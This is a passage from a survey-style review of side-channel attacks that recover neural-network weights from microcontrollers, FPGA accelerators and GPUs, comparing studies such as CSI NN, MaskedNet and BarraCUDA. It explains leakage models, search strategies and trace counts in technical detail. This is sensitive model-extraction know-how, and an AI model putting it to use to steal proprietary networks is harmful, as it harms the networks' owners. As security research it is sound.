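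The 2018 preprint by Batina and colleagues covered only multilayer perceptrons, networks made entirely of dense layers. The 2019 paper tested two of these on the Cortex-M3. One had four hidden layers of 50, 30, 20 and 50 neurons and was a tool for side-channel analysis, of the kind security laboratories use to test chips. The original network was 60.9% accurate and the copy 60.87%. A run took 9.8 milliseconds, too long to record whole at a good resolution, so the researchers measured two neighbouring layers at a time.

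The other perceptron classified MNIST digits and had four hidden layers of 200 neurons. The original scored 98.16% and the copy 98.15%. The average error of a weight was 0.0025, as expected if every weight was recovered correctly to the nearest 0.01.

This result is hard to assess because, as Joud and colleagues point out, *CSI NN* gives little detail on how the attack scales from one weight to a complete network. With 28×28 pixels as input, the digit classifier has about 279,000 weights. At four bytes each, they would take up 1.1 MB, roughly twice the chip's 512 KB of flash memory, and the paper does not explain how they fit.

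The 2019 paper also added a convolutional network with three convolutional layers, three pooling layers (which shrink the image by keeping only the largest of several neighbouring values) and one dense layer. It classified images from CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 colour photographs (32×32 pixels) in ten classes. The network used CMSIS-NN, Arm's neural network library for its microcontrollers, which stores weights as 8-bit integers. The original network's accuracy was 78.47%, compared with 78.11% for the recovered one.

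Recovering these integer weights took far more traces than recovering the floating-point ones. When the attack targeted the product in the wide format in which the chip first stores it, the correlation was about 0.1 and the attack needed around 50,000 traces. Some software shortens the product to eight bits straight after the multiplication. Targeting that shorter value raised the correlation to 0.34 and reduced the number of traces to about 10,000. The rule of thumb $28/\rho^2$ gives only 2,800 and 242 traces for these correlations, but it doesn't account for how similar the products of neighbouring weights are.

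The pooling layers have no weights, and the attacker can recognise the usual type by its comparisons or guess it. The paper gives no average weight error for the convolutional network, so the preserved accuracy is the main evidence that the recovery worked. Joud and colleagues also note that the paper does not discuss how features specific to convolutional networks, such as the reuse of each weight, affect the attack.

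### Recovering all 32 bits

Recovering weights to a precision of 0.01 may be enough for a copy that classifies well. Joud and colleagues needed more precise weights because they wanted a copy that gives the same answers as the original, including its mistakes. Testing every 32-bit value would take too long, so they narrowed the search in steps.

The search begins with the 65,536 combinations of the eight exponent bits and the first eight fraction bits. It leaves out the sign, sets the remaining bits to zero and discards values outside a plausible range, such as 0 to 5. Correlation analysis then picks the five best candidates. The search tests evenly spaced values in a narrow interval around each one, keeps the best five overall, and repeats this with narrower intervals. In the researchers' simulations, the interval shrank from 0.05 to 0.001 and then to 0.00002. Each round uses all 32 bits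 of the predicted product, so it can correct small errors from the round before.

They tested this on a Cortex-M7 without opening the chip package. For each experiment on single multiplications, they recorded 150,000 runs and averaged them in groups of 50 to obtain 3,000 cleaner traces. They recovered the weight 0.793281 with an error of about 0.00000004, which is close to the rounding error of the 32-bit format. They wrote the program themselves and switched off the compiler's optimisations, so that the chip stored every product in memory. Commercial software is normally optimised and might keep intermediate results in registers instead.

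Fillo and colleagues used a different approach, a template attack, in which the attacker first measures how a device leaks and then uses those measurements in place of an assumed leakage model. They loaded a Cortex-M4 with 500 sets of random weights and recorded 100 traces for each set, or 50,000 in all. In this phase, the attacker knows the inputs and the weight of interest, so he can calculate every product. The researchers grouped the traces by the Hamming weight of the product and calculated each group's average power draw at the five selected moments. The templates consist of these averages and the typical size and pattern of the noise.

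To attack an unknown weight, they calculated which template each candidate $\hat w$ predicts for each trace and scored how well the measurements fit:

$$L(\hat w) = -\frac{1}{2}\sum_{i=1}^{N} (\mathbf t_i - \boldsymbol\mu_i)^T\, \boldsymbol\Sigma^{-1} (\mathbf t_i - \boldsymbol\mu_i)$$

Here $\mathbf t_i$ contains the five measurements from trace $i$, $\boldsymbol\mu_i$ contains the five averages from the predicted template and $\boldsymbol\Sigma$ describes the noise. The closer the measurements are to the predicted averages, the higher the score. Dividing by the noise gives less weight to moments when the measurements are noisy.

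A template contains the actual power level for each Hamming weight, so unlike correlation, it can separate two candidates when one always predicts exactly one more 1 bit than the other. This works only if the power levels are the same during the attack as during profiling.

The search again went from coarse to fine. It tested 40,001 values between −2 and 2 and kept the best six peaks, then tested 201 closely spaced values around each of them. The last step tested the nearest 512 representable numbers on either side of the best result, together with their negatives and versions scaled by powers of two. The search covered about 64,000 candidates in total.

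The true weight was 1.43. The six finalists of the coarse search were a value close to the true weight, its negative, and a half, a quarter, an eighth and a sixteenth of it. Scale and sign were therefore the main difficulty here too. In one series of traces, the true weight outscored all 1,024 of its nearest neighbours after seven traces, but it took 446 traces to outscore the last of its power-of-two multiples.

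Fillo and colleagues repeated the attack 100 times on random selections from 5,000 traces. They recovered the weight bit for bit in 88% of cases with 73 traces, 99% with 171, and 100% with 263 or more, up to the maximum of 500. However, all 100 repetitions targeted the same weight, so the success rate measures how much the result depends on the choice of traces, not how often the attack would succeed on other weights.

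The conditions were also favourable. The target was the network's very first weight, so the attacker could choose its input directly and had no previous sum to get wrong. The researchers prepared and carried out the attack on the same board. They leave other devices, other recording sessions and deeper layers to future work. They did not run correlation analysis on the same traces, so it is unclear how much of the result is due to the templates and how much to the strong signal.

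### Signs, biases and mistakes that spread

In a complete network, one wrongly recovered weight gives every neuron in the next layer a wrong input, which Joud and colleagues call the snowball effect. The attacker also has to match each weight to the right neuron. All the neurons in a layer multiply the same inputs, so several candidates may fit at different moments in the trace. Joud and colleagues dealt with this by assuming that the chip computes the neurons in order and searching for each weight only after the moment when the previous one leaked.

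They recovered the signs from the running total, because it is hard to infer the sign of a weight from a single product after a ReLU. Suppose the first product brings the total to 1.0 and the second has a size of 0.3. The total becomes 1.3 if the two weights have the same sign and 0.7 if they have opposite signs. The attacker can therefore find each sign relative to that of the first weight, then use the output of the ReLU to determine whether all of them must be reversed.

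This worked on the real chip for a neuron with four weights. In simulations with little noise, it recovered the correct sign for 91.6% of the weights, but recovered every sign correctly in only 78.8% of the neurons. If errors were independent between neurons, all the signs in a layer of ten such neurons would be correct only about 9% of the time.

The largest network that Joud and colleagues recovered from the Cortex-M7 had five layers and 64 weights. They recovered 61 of the weights to within 0.0000001, and the largest error was 0.00000667. The researchers had made up the weights rather than taking them from a working network. All the weights were positive, and the network had no biases.

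Biases are hard to recover because the chip adds them to the total instead of multiplying them by an input. A floating-point number has a fixed number of digits, so adding a small number to a large one loses part of the small one. Near 1,000,000, neighbouring 32-bit values are 0.0625 apart, so adding a bias of 0.01 changes nothing. In simulations, Joud and colleagues recovered 96.8% of the weights to within 0.001 but only 35.8% of the biases, counting only those whose sign they had found correctly. They suspect that the random inputs made the totals much larger than the biases, so better-chosen inputs might help. Some programs start the sum with the bias instead of adding it at the end, which their method cannot handle directly.

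In *Side-Channel Analysis of OpenVINO-based Neural Network Models*, Jap, Breier and colleagues (2024) examined what such errors do to a large network. OpenVINO is an open-source toolkit for running trained networks, mostly on Intel hardware. They used an 8-bit version of GoogleNet v1, a convolutional image classifier with 6.8 million parameters. The researchers tested several boards to see how unequally the different bits of a number leak, but then generated all the traces by simulation, so none of the recovered parameters came from a measured device.

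They simulated 250 attacks on weights and 250 on biases for each of three situations, with 100,000 traces per attack, and then simulated the recovery of the whole network. The original classified 62.36% of images correctly:

| How the bits leak | Attacker's leakage model | Weights correct | Biases correct | Accuracy of the copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Almost equally | Hamming weight | 80.7% | 29.6% | 61.36% |
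| Very unequally | Hamming weight | 33.5% | 7.6% | 0.10% |
| Very unequally | True strength of each bit | 46.7% | 100% | 59.29% |

Random guessing would also achieve 0.10% accuracy with the usual 1,000 classes of ImageNet, the image collection used for the test. Errors in the biases probably caused this collapse. The recovered weights in this case, on a scale from −127 to 127, were off by only 1.04 on average, less than in either of the other cases, but the biases were off by 26,015 on average. When the bits leaked almost equally, only 29.6% of the biases were exactly right, but their average error was 0.19 and the copy still worked.

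The loss of one percentage point, which the paper's abstract gives as its main result, therefore applies to a simulated chip whose leakage the attacker's model describes well. Without a second device to practise on, the attacker cannot easily tell whether the model also describes the real chip well. Jap and his co-authors consider the worst case rare in practice.

### What counted as recovered

The studies use the word "recovered" for quite different results:

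| Study | Source of the traces | What the researchers recovered | Biases | Standard of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Batina and colleagues (2019) | Electromagnetic measurements | Two perceptrons and one convolutional network | Not mentioned | Weights to about 0.01, accuracy within 0.36 points |
| Joud and colleagues | Electromagnetic measurements | Up to 64 weights in an untrained network | Only in simulation | Errors of a few millionths or less |
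| Jap and colleagues | Simulation | 6.8 million parameters | Included | Accuracy within one point in the best case |
| Fillo and colleagues | Power measurements | One weight | Set to zero | All 32 bits |

A precision of 0.01 leaves 1,001 possible values between −5 and 5, or about ten bits of information out of 32. Joud and colleagues' errors were very small, but their recovery was not always exact. They recovered the weight 0.00123456 with an error of 0.00000004, a gap that contains about 360 distinct 32-bit numbers. An error that small hardly matters for a classifier, but only Fillo and colleagues demonstrated bit-for-bit recovery of a 32-bit weight from measured traces.

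Trace counts are not directly comparable either. Horváth, Lauret and colleagues observe in *SoK*, a survey of physical attacks on neural networks, that the attacks depend heavily on the platform and assume different kinds of attacker. Two hundred traces from an opened 8-bit chip, 3,000 averaged traces from a sealed Cortex-M7 and 263 traces from a board the attacker has already profiled represent different amounts of work.

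## Recovering weights from FPGA accelerators

A microcontroller multiplies one weight at a time, whereas an FPGA can run hundreds of multipliers and adders in the same clock cycle. A power trace records their combined power consumption, so the partial sum under attack contributes only a small part of each measurement. The rest acts as noise unless the attacker can predict it. Horvath and colleagues conclude in *Kraken* that parallel hardware needs more refined leakage models. FPGA designs are usually also pipelined, so the circuit starts on new data before it has finished with the old. Gupta and colleagues give parallelism and pipelining as one reason there were so few attacks on hardware accelerators.

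The attacker also has to know the order in which the circuit performs its operations. Two circuits can compute the same layer but add the products in a different order, and so keep different partial sums in their registers. Most FPGA studies therefore assume that the attacker knows the circuit in detail. In *MaskedNet*, Dubey, Cammarota and Aysu (2019) justify this assumption by arguing that such designs are typically public and only the trained parameters are secret.

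A circuit like the one Dubey and his co-authors built takes the same number of clock cycles for every input, so a given sum appears at the same point in every trace. This makes the traces easier to compare than those from a microcontroller, because the attacker doesn't have to realign them, but it also means the attacker cannot read weights from the timing.

Yoshida and colleagues made the first attempt to recover weights from an FPGA in 2019. According to Méndez Real and Salvador, they recorded electromagnetic traces of a three-layer perceptron and recovered 19 of 20 weights, which the circuit stored as 8-bit numbers. Encrypting the weights in external memory would not have stopped the attack, because the accelerator decrypts them before it multiplies. However, Li, Tiwari and Orshansky point out in *Power-Based Attacks on Spatial DNN Accelerators* (2021) that this accelerator had only one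 processing unit. It processed the weights one by one, much as a microcontroller does, so the result is weak evidence that the attack would work on parallel hardware.

### A column of cells

Many accelerators, including Google's TPUs, multiply matrices with a systolic array, a grid of identical cells. In the common version that Li and colleagues studied, each cell holds one weight while the inputs pass through. In every clock cycle, a cell multiplies its weight by the incoming input, adds the partial sum from the cell above and passes the result to the cell below.

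Li and colleagues began with a single column of three cells, which held the weights 120, 73 and −96. Suppose it receives three sets of inputs, $a$, $b$ and $c$, with three numbers in each. The cells then compute the following sums:

| Clock cycle | Top cell | Middle cell | Bottom cell |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $120a_1$ | – | – |
| 2 | $120b_1$ | $120a_1 + 73a_2$ | – |
| 3 | $120c_1$ | $120b_1 + 73b_2$ | $120a_1 + 73a_2 - 96a_3$ |
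| 4 | – | $120c_1 + 73c_2$ | $120b_1 + 73b_2 - 96b_3$ |
| 5 | – | – | $120c_1 + 73c_2 - 96c_3$ |

In the third cycle all three cells are busy, but each processes a different set of inputs. With random inputs, the activity of the other two cells is unrelated to the sum under attack and averages out over many traces.

Li and colleagues predicted the Hamming distance between the old and new sums in a register. For a candidate $w$ in the top cell, the prediction for the second cycle is

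$$\mathrm{HW}(a_1 w \oplus b_1 w)$$

This did not identify the top weight even with 100,000 traces, and the true value ranked only about 50th among the 256 candidates. The top cell has no previous sum to add, so its weight is ambiguous in the same way as the first weight of any kernel.

Li and colleagues solved this by postponing the choice of the top weight. They kept its 50 best candidates, found the best middle weight for each, and then found the best bottom weight for each pair. Of the 50 resulting combinations, they chose the one with the highest correlation. This recovered all three weights with 20,000 traces, at a correlation of 0.063. They raised the number of traces in steps of 10,000, so the attack may have needed somewhat fewer.

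The researchers chose to keep 50 candidates because they knew where the true weight ranked, which a real attacker would not. Keeping all 256 would remove the need for that knowledge and still require only about 131,000 tests, compared with 16.8 million to test every combination of three 8-bit weights.

### Three columns side by side

A full systolic array has several columns. Each input moves from left to right through all of them, so every column multiplies the same inputs by its own weights. For a convolutional layer, each column can hold a different kernel.

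Li and colleagues built a 3×3 array and repeated the attack with 460,000 traces. They recovered only three of the nine weights, those in the right-hand column, for which 20,000 traces would have been enough. They then ran each input from the original recordings on a second, identical device with all its weights set to zero, and subtracted the resulting trace from the original. This removed the power that the array uses for everything except the multiplications and additions, but the attack still recovered only the right-hand column.

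When Li and colleagues simulated the same 460,000 runs without noise, the attack failed on the same two columns, so more traces or better equipment would not have solved the problem. Keeping more candidates would not have fully solved it either. In the attack that used the second device, the 50 finalists included the correct combination for the left-hand column, but 31 others fitted better.

This happens because the columns share their inputs. One cycle after an input enters the top left cell, it reaches the top cell of the next column, while the partial sum that contains it moves down to the second cell of the left-hand column. Both cells now process values that depend on the same input, so their activity is related and does not average out. The Hamming distances of one such pair had a correlation of 0.29. The rule of thumb $28/\rho^2$ does not apply here because it treats everything else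 in the trace as random noise.

When Li and colleagues set the weights in two of the three columns to zero, they could recover the remaining column with at most 30,000 traces. They therefore attacked the array one column at a time. After recovering the right-hand column, they loaded its weights onto the second device, left the others at zero, and recorded a trace for each of the original inputs. They then subtracted these traces from the originals, which removed the right-hand column's contribution and exposed the middle column. A second round of subtraction exposed the left-hand column.

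This recovered all nine weights. Li and colleagues recorded 60,000 traces from the target and 120,000 from the second device, though 40,000 from the target were enough. They had to use the Hamming distance, since neither the Hamming weight nor the flips of a single bit recovered any weights, even with 460,000 traces.

Yoshida and colleagues had already attacked 3×3 arrays in 2020 and 2021. According to Méndez Real and Salvador, Yoshida's group attacked the cells one after another, using the power draw and the Hamming distance, and needed 100,000 traces to recover nine 8-bit weights. Their success is hard to reconcile with Li and colleagues' finding that the standard attack fails on a 3×3 array even without noise. One of Yoshida's two circuits followed the TPU design, so its columns should have interfered in the same way. Differences in the weights, inputs or circuit details may explain why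 the attack worked.

Both groups put only the array on the FPGA, not a complete network. Li and colleagues also ran it at 1.5 MHz because of their oscilloscope's limited sampling rate, and placed each cell in its own region of the chip. A column of three cells would have to load the 27 weights of a 3×3 kernel for colour images in nine parts. In Li and colleagues' design, each part starts a new sum from zero, so the attacker faces the problem of the first weight nine times.

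Larger arrays would be harder still. The array in Google's first TPU had 256 columns. Attacking them one at a time would take 255 rounds of subtraction, or about 10 million traces from the second device if 40,000 per round were still enough. More would probably be needed, because the first column attacked would have 255 others interfering with it. A mistake in one column would also leave an error in every later subtraction. Li and colleagues suggest measuring the electromagnetic field instead of the power draw, since a fine probe might pick up individual columns or even cells.

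### An adder tree with binary weights

A circuit can also add many products at once with an adder tree, instead of passing a sum from cell to cell. The first stage adds the products in pairs, the second adds the results in pairs, and so on until one number remains. Dubey and colleagues attacked such a tree on an FPGA that classified MNIST digits. The network was binarized, so each weight was +1 or −1 and the circuit either kept a pixel's value or reversed its sign.

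Take four pixels with values 10, 20, 30 and 40 and weights +1, −1, +1 and +1. The first stage computes 10 − 20 = −10 and 30 + 40 = 70, and the second computes −10 + 70 = 60. An image has 784 pixels, so the tree needs ten stages. A register holds each intermediate sum for one clock cycle, and the number of weights that affect it doubles from stage to stage:

| Stage | Pixels in each sum | Possible combinations of weights |
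|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 4 |
| 2 | 4 | 16 |
| 3 | 8 | 256 |
| 4 | 16 | 65,536 |
| 5 | 32 | 4.3 billion |

Dubey and colleagues targeted the second stage, where they had to test 16 candidates. The circuit starts on a new neuron every clock cycle, so before each update a register holds the sum of the same four pixels with the preceding neuron's weights. The attacker also needs those weights to predict the Hamming distance, so they recover the weights one neuron at a time, in order. The correct candidate stood out with 99.99% confidence after 40,000 to 45,000 power traces.

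One wrong candidate, with all four signs reversed, also matched the traces, because negating both the old and the new sum leaves the number of flipped bits nearly the same. Dubey and colleagues expected this and did not consider it an obstacle. An attacker could probably determine the relative signs of two neighbouring groups at the third stage, where the circuit adds their sums.

The abstract of *MaskedNet* gives a much lower figure of 200 traces, but Dubey and colleagues measured this on a different circuit, a protected version with the protection switched off. The figure for the original, unprotected circuit is about 45,000 traces, and they describe even these conditions as very friendly to the attacker because the board produces little noise.

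The network has about 2.9 million weights, and the demonstrated attack on the original circuit recovers one group of four. According to Dubey and colleagues, an attacker can reuse the same traces for the remaining weights. The biases in this network are ordinary integers, and the attacker would recover them at the end of the tree, where the circuit adds them to the complete sum. Recovering four weights supports the method, but it does not show how often the method would fail over millions of weights, or how a wrong weight in one layer would affect the next.

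### What binary weights leave out

Each binary weight has only two candidates, so a 3×3 kernel has 512 possible versions. That is only twice as many as a single 8-bit weight has, so an attacker can test the whole kernel at once. Binary weights also avoid most of the problems that make other weights hard to recover. They all have the same magnitude, so the attacker only has to find the sign and cannot get the scale wrong or confuse a weight with a slightly larger one.

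The share of weights recovered also means less for a binary network. Random guessing gets half of them right, so an attacker who gets 60% right has learned very little. With 8-bit weights, random guessing gets fewer than one in 200 right, so 60% would be clear evidence of a working attack.

Dubey and colleagues' network had only dense layers, but other researchers have recovered binary weights from circuits that run convolutional layers. Horváth and colleagues' *SoK* lists a 2021 attack in which Yli-Mäyry and colleagues recovered the number and types of layers and the kernel sizes of a binarized network on an FPGA, and then its one-bit weights. The attacker had to know the inputs but not the architecture. Regazzoni and colleagues had recovered layers and one-bit weights from a binarized network in 2020.

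These studies support the claim that an attacker can recover weights from a binarized convolutional network on an FPGA. They are weak evidence for ordinary convolutional networks, whose weights usually have 8 or 16 bits. Li and colleagues noted that the work on the adder-tree attack left open whether the method works for 8-bit weights. Their own experiments with the 3×3 array show that recovering 8-bit weights is possible but can require a second device and several rounds of measurements.

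### DeepEM and the word "extraction"

DeepEM, an attack published by Yu and colleagues in 2020, combined electromagnetic traces with queries to the network. It targeted binarized convolutional networks on an FPGA, including a 12-layer ConvNet and a 23-layer VGGNet, and the attacker initially knew neither the architecture nor the weights. According to Méndez Real and Salvador, the traces show where one layer ends and the next begins, and a layer's duration indicates roughly how many parameters it has. To limit the number of possible architectures, Yu and colleagues allowed only a few kernel sizes and assumed that the hidden layers were identical.

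The attacker did not use the traces after that. Instead, the attacker sent the network images designed to lie near the boundary between two classes, where a small change alters the answer. The attacker used these images and the network's answers to train substitute networks with the most plausible architectures, then chose the most accurate one. The loss of accuracy compared with the original ranged from 1.1% to 26.2%, depending on the network.

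Méndez Real and Salvador, as well as Gupta and colleagues, classify this attack as recovering both the architecture and the weights. Horváth and colleagues classify it as recovering only the architecture, which better describes the role of the emanations. No step of the attack compares a candidate weight with a trace. The substitute's weights come from training, so even high accuracy would not show that the original weights leak. Because the networks are binarized, about half of the substitute's weights would match the original's by chance.

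DeepEM is still a serious attack, because the owner may lose the commercial value of the network even if the copy has different weights. But query limits would hinder it, as they do other attacks that train a copy.

### Commercial accelerators

The researchers had designed the systolic arrays and the adder tree themselves. An attacker usually does not have the design of a commercial accelerator. Gupta and colleagues describe an attempt by Won and colleagues to recover weights from Intel's Neural Compute Stick, a USB device with a dedicated chip. Using correlation analysis of electromagnetic traces, Won and colleagues found some leakage related to the weights of a binarized network, but they could not recover all the weights and had difficulty telling when in the trace the network was running.

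In *Side-Channel-Assisted Reverse-Engineering of Encrypted DNN Hardware Accelerator IP and Attack Surface Exploration*, Gongye, Luo and colleagues (2024) attacked the DPU, an accelerator that AMD supplies for its FPGAs. The design is encrypted, so users can run it but not inspect it. Gongye and colleagues first used side-channel measurements to work out how the hardware is organised, then attacked the weights. Theirs is the only attack listed in *SoK* that recovers 8-bit weights from a convolutional network on an FPGA. It is therefore the strongest evidence that keeping the circuit secret doesn't protect the weights.

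On a cautious reading, Gongye and colleagues can recover individual 8-bit weights from the DPU, but their recovery of a complete trained network remains unconfirmed. According to a summary of Gongye's conference talk, they recovered all the parameters. But Qaiss and colleagues, who cite the study, know of no attack that has extracted the weights of every layer of a realistic trained model from an edge device. They describe earlier results on FPGAs and GPUs as covering toy examples or at most two layers of a larger network.

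More recent attacks on dedicated accelerators have mostly tried to recover the network's configuration. TPUXtract, published in 2025, targets Google's Edge TPU, a small chip for running networks on local devices. The researchers' university, NC State, calls it the first successful model extraction attack on this chip. It recovers settings such as every layer's type, number of nodes and kernel size, but no weights. "Extraction" therefore covers even less here than it did for DeepEM, which produced a trained copy of the network.

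In *Side-Channel Extraction of Dataflow AI Accelerator Hardware Parameters*, Lomet, Salvador and colleagues (2025) recovered the hardware configuration of accelerators built with FINN, a framework that generates an FPGA circuit for a given network. They did not recover the weights either, but knowing the configuration could help an attacker predict which partial sums the circuit stores. In the earlier *NNReArch*, Luo, Duan and colleagues (2022) used electromagnetic traces to study how the emanations of the Versatile Tensor Accelerator, an open-source design, depend on the network's architecture.

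### Measuring from inside the chip

FPGAs are also unusual because an attacker may not need physical access. Some cloud providers rent them out, and researchers have studied sharing one chip among several customers. On a shared chip, one customer can build a circuit that senses small changes in the supply voltage while another customer's network is running. Méndez Real and Salvador describe experiments in which Moini and colleagues did this in 2021 on two FPGA boards and on a type of FPGA that Amazon offers in its cloud.

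Moini and colleagues recovered the outlines of MNIST digits from a binarized network, but not the network's weights. The sensor had to sit directly next to the network's circuit, and the victim had to submit the same image up to 6,000 times so that the attacker could average out the noise. Recovering weights this way would be harder, because correlation analysis needs known inputs and another customer's inputs are normally private. An attacker who could query the victim's network would know the inputs, but would still have to detect a single partial sum with a sensor much cruder than an oscilloscope.

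## Recovering weights from GPUs

The systolic arrays that Li and colleagues attacked on an FPGA had at most nine cells. Even the small GPU on a Jetson Nano has 128 arithmetic units (CUDA cores), running at up to 920 MHz. The order of the work also varies slightly from run to run, because the GPU schedules calculations while the program runs. For several years, attacks on GPUs recovered only the network's architecture. As far as Horvath and colleagues know, their *BarraCUDA* was the first to recover weights. They posted a preprint in 2023 and presented the final version at the USENIX Security conference in August 2025.

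### Threads, warps and Tensor Cores

A GPU program consists of many threads, which all run the same code on different data. The GPU distributes them among its streaming multiprocessors, or SMs, each of which has its own arithmetic units, registers and fast memory. The Jetson Nano has one SM and the newer Jetson Orin Nano has eight. An SM divides its threads into groups of 32, called warps, and the threads of a warp normally carry out the same instruction at the same time.

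In both GPUs, an SM has four processing units, each of which can start an instruction for one warp per clock cycle, so up to four warps, or 128 threads, can start an instruction together. A scheduler picks the next warp from those that are ready. If a warp is still waiting for data from memory, another goes first, so the same multiplication may happen a few cycles earlier in one run than in the next.

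The Orin Nano also has 32 Tensor Cores. On ordinary CUDA cores, each thread multiplies a few numbers per instruction. A single Tensor Core instruction multiplies two small matrices, which the 32 threads of a warp supply jointly. This is much faster, so programs for large networks rely heavily on Tensor Cores. BarraCUDA attacked programs that use only CUDA cores, while *Kraken* attacked Tensor Cores.

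### Why the weights took longer

A network's architecture shows up in long-lasting features of the trace. A layer occupies the GPU for thousands of clock cycles, and its duration hardly changes if two warps run in a different order. But a weight affects a few bits in a register at one moment, and at 920 MHz a clock cycle lasts about a nanosecond.

In a 2024 talk, Horvath and colleagues listed the main difficulties. The high clock frequency requires a fast oscilloscope, and the clock is unstable, so the traces drift out of alignment. Other threads, the rest of the chip and the operating system add noise. Because scheduling is uncertain, the attacker needs more traces. With so many threads running at once, it is unclear which values a leakage model should include.

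The sums that other threads compute probably explain only a small part of the noise. Suppose the Jetson Nano updates 256 partial sums in one clock cycle, two for each of 128 threads, and that all of them contribute equally and independently to the signal. Each would then have a correlation of $1/\sqrt{256}$, or 0.0625, with the total. By the rule of thumb $28/\rho^2$, an attacker would need about 7,200 traces. BarraCUDA needed up to 20 million, so most of the noise must come from other sources, such as the rest of the chip, the measuring equipment and poorly aligned traces.

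### Finding the partial sums in the code

TensorRT, Nvidia's software for running trained networks, has several ways to compute a layer. It times them on the GPU and uses the fastest, so the order of the additions can differ between boards and between layers of the same network. Horvath and colleagues did not have the source code, so they translated the compiled programs into lists of GPU instructions and worked out the order from those.

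All the convolution programs examined have the same three parts. Each program first prepares 64 registers for running totals, then loads weights and inputs and adds up their products, and finally adds the biases and applies ReLU. The threads wait for one another between parts, and the signal drops almost to zero while they wait, so the attacker can see where each part begins.

For FP16 weights, one instruction performs two multiplications and two additions. Each half of a 32-bit register holds a 16-bit running total of the products for a different input channel. Suppose the weights for one channel are 0.5 and −1.2 with inputs 2 and 1, and the weights for the other are 0.3 and 0.7 with inputs 4 and 1. The first total goes from 1.0 to −0.2 and the second from 1.2 to 1.9. The program adds the two totals together only at the end, which gives 1.7. An attacker who assumed a single running total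 would look for 1.0, 2.2, 1.0 and 1.7, but 2.2 never occurs.

The INT8 program for the Orin Nano adds four products at a time to a 32-bit total. If the input image has one channel, as in BarraCUDA's test, only one of the four slots in the first layer contains data, so the attacker can still guess one weight at a time. A colour image fills three slots, and deeper layers normally fill all four.

### Finding the place and the moment

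The researchers removed the heatsinks from both boards and cooled the chips with a fan. On the Jetson Nano, they picked up a usable signal at several points on the chip and between two capacitors in the power supply. They chose the capacitors because the probe is easier to place there. On the Orin Nano, the same probe detected no signal from the GPU above the chip, but it did detect one next to some nearby capacitors. A probe for higher frequencies did pick up a usable signal above the chip.

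To find out when each weight in a kernel leaks, the researchers ran the t-test described earlier on one weight at a time. They set all the other weights to zero so that only the weight being tested affected the result. This is slow because TensorRT has to set up a new session on the GPU each time a weight changes. The bias leaked much more clearly than the weights.

The unstable clock made it difficult to compare traces at a single moment. The researchers tried a method that aligns the traces at every point, but it also weakened the leak, so they used it only to find the relevant moments and then returned to the original traces. For each weight, they selected the short stretch in which it leaks and shifted every trace until that stretch matched a reference as closely as possible. They tested each candidate value against 32 samples from this stretch.

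The attacker has to repeat this profiling for each new combination of network, board and software, because any of these can change the program that TensorRT selects.

### What BarraCUDA recovered

The main target was a variant of EfficientNet-B0, an image classifier. Its convolutional layers normally have no biases, so Horvath and colleagues added some to the first layer to test whether they could recover them. The network's weights were random. Qaiss and colleagues, who corresponded with the BarraCUDA team, report that the weights came from a uniform distribution between −5 and 5, and that the attack on each weight used the true values of the earlier ones.

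The four published FP16 weight values are 0.8223, −0.7705, −0.5137 and −0.6406. Four random draws between −5 and 5 would all fall between −1 and 1 only about once in 600 attempts. Either the researchers did not pick these examples at random, or some of the experiments used a narrower range.

The number of traces needed to bring the true value to rank 0 depended mostly on the board and the number format:

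| Board | Layer | Format | Traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jetson Nano | First convolutional layer, weights and biases | FP16 | Up to 20 million |
| Jetson Nano | Second convolutional layer, weights | FP16 | Up to 20 million |
| Orin Nano | First convolutional layer, one image at a time | INT8 | 300,000 on average, up to 3 million |
| Orin Nano | First convolutional layer, 16 images at a time | INT8 | 500,000 |
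| Orin Nano | Separate network with one dense layer | INT8 | 300,000 on average |

On the Jetson Nano, the number of traces needed varied widely between parameters. One bias took 5 million, while a first-layer weight that the team showed in the 2024 talk stood out after about 2 million. Recording the traces took ten days, and aligning them took another one or two. On the Orin Nano, recording and alignment took one day each.

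The difference between the boards is surprising, because the Orin Nano has eight times as many CUDA cores and should be noisier. The number format probably accounts for much of the difference. An FP16 weight has far more candidates than an INT8 weight, and many of them would produce almost the same leakage. The 32-bit integer total may also produce a stronger signal. Going from 5 to −3 in two's complement flips 29 of the 32 bits, whereas a 16-bit floating-point total can flip at most 16.

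It is unclear how many parameters BarraCUDA recovered. Its summary of results lists 9,564 parameters from two layers on the Jetson Nano and 316 from one layer on the Orin Nano, but the text describes extracting a kernel from the first two layers, and the graphs show individual weights and biases. At six minutes of computation each, 9,564 parameters would take one GPU about 40 days, which is feasible with several GPUs. The paper does not report how often attempts failed.

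#### Several images at once

GPUs often process several inputs together in a batch, which makes the weights somewhat harder to recover. With 16 images instead of one, the first layer used 7,232 threads instead of 512, but the number of traces needed rose only from about 300,000 to 500,000. The increase was this small because the GPU cannot run all those threads at once. Most of them have to wait, so a larger batch mainly makes the run longer. Recording and aligning the traces for 16 images took five days.

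A larger batch could even help the attacker, because every image passes through the same kernels, so each trace contains more partial sums that depend on the same weight. BarraCUDA used only one of these sums and left the others to future work.

#### Dense and deeper layers

The dense layer had 784 inputs and 512 neurons, or about 401,000 weights. To isolate one weight, the researchers set three of every four inputs to zero. All the neurons receive the same inputs, so the same traces can be used for every neuron. Four sets of traces, each with a different one of the four inputs left on, should cover every weight. The computation would be a bigger problem, because at five minutes per weight, a single GPU would need almost four years. The published graphs show the recovery of one weight, the eighth weight of the first neuron.

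The researchers did not attack any INT8 layer beyond the first in a convolutional network, because the sums in deeper layers depend on four unknown weights at once. They suggest two ways to isolate one weight by having the inputs to the other three be zero. One is to choose images that produce those zeros, which requires solving a system of equations and may not work in practice. The other is to record traces for many random images and keep only the traces in which the three inputs happen to be zero.

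ReLU makes selecting traces more practical because it produces many zeros. If half of a layer's inputs were zero, independently, one trace in eight would qualify for a given weight. The attacker would then need about 2.4 million traces to obtain 300,000 useful ones, and would also need the weights of all the earlier layers to know which traces qualify.

TensorRT stores the biases of INT8 networks as 32-bit floating-point numbers, which have too many possible values for the researchers' computers to test. An attacker who recovered every weight in the first layer would therefore still lack its biases and could not calculate the exact inputs to the second layer.

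#### The cost of a whole network

Horvath and colleagues wrote their own GPU program for the correlation analysis, which ran five to ten times faster than an existing CPU program. With the traces aligned, it took six minutes to recover an FP16 weight and five minutes to recover an INT8 weight. In the 2024 talk, they estimated that attacking a network with 5 million weights would cost $50,000 to $60,000. At five minutes per weight, the attack would take a single GPU about 48 years, so the estimate implies a price of roughly 13 cents per GPU-hour.

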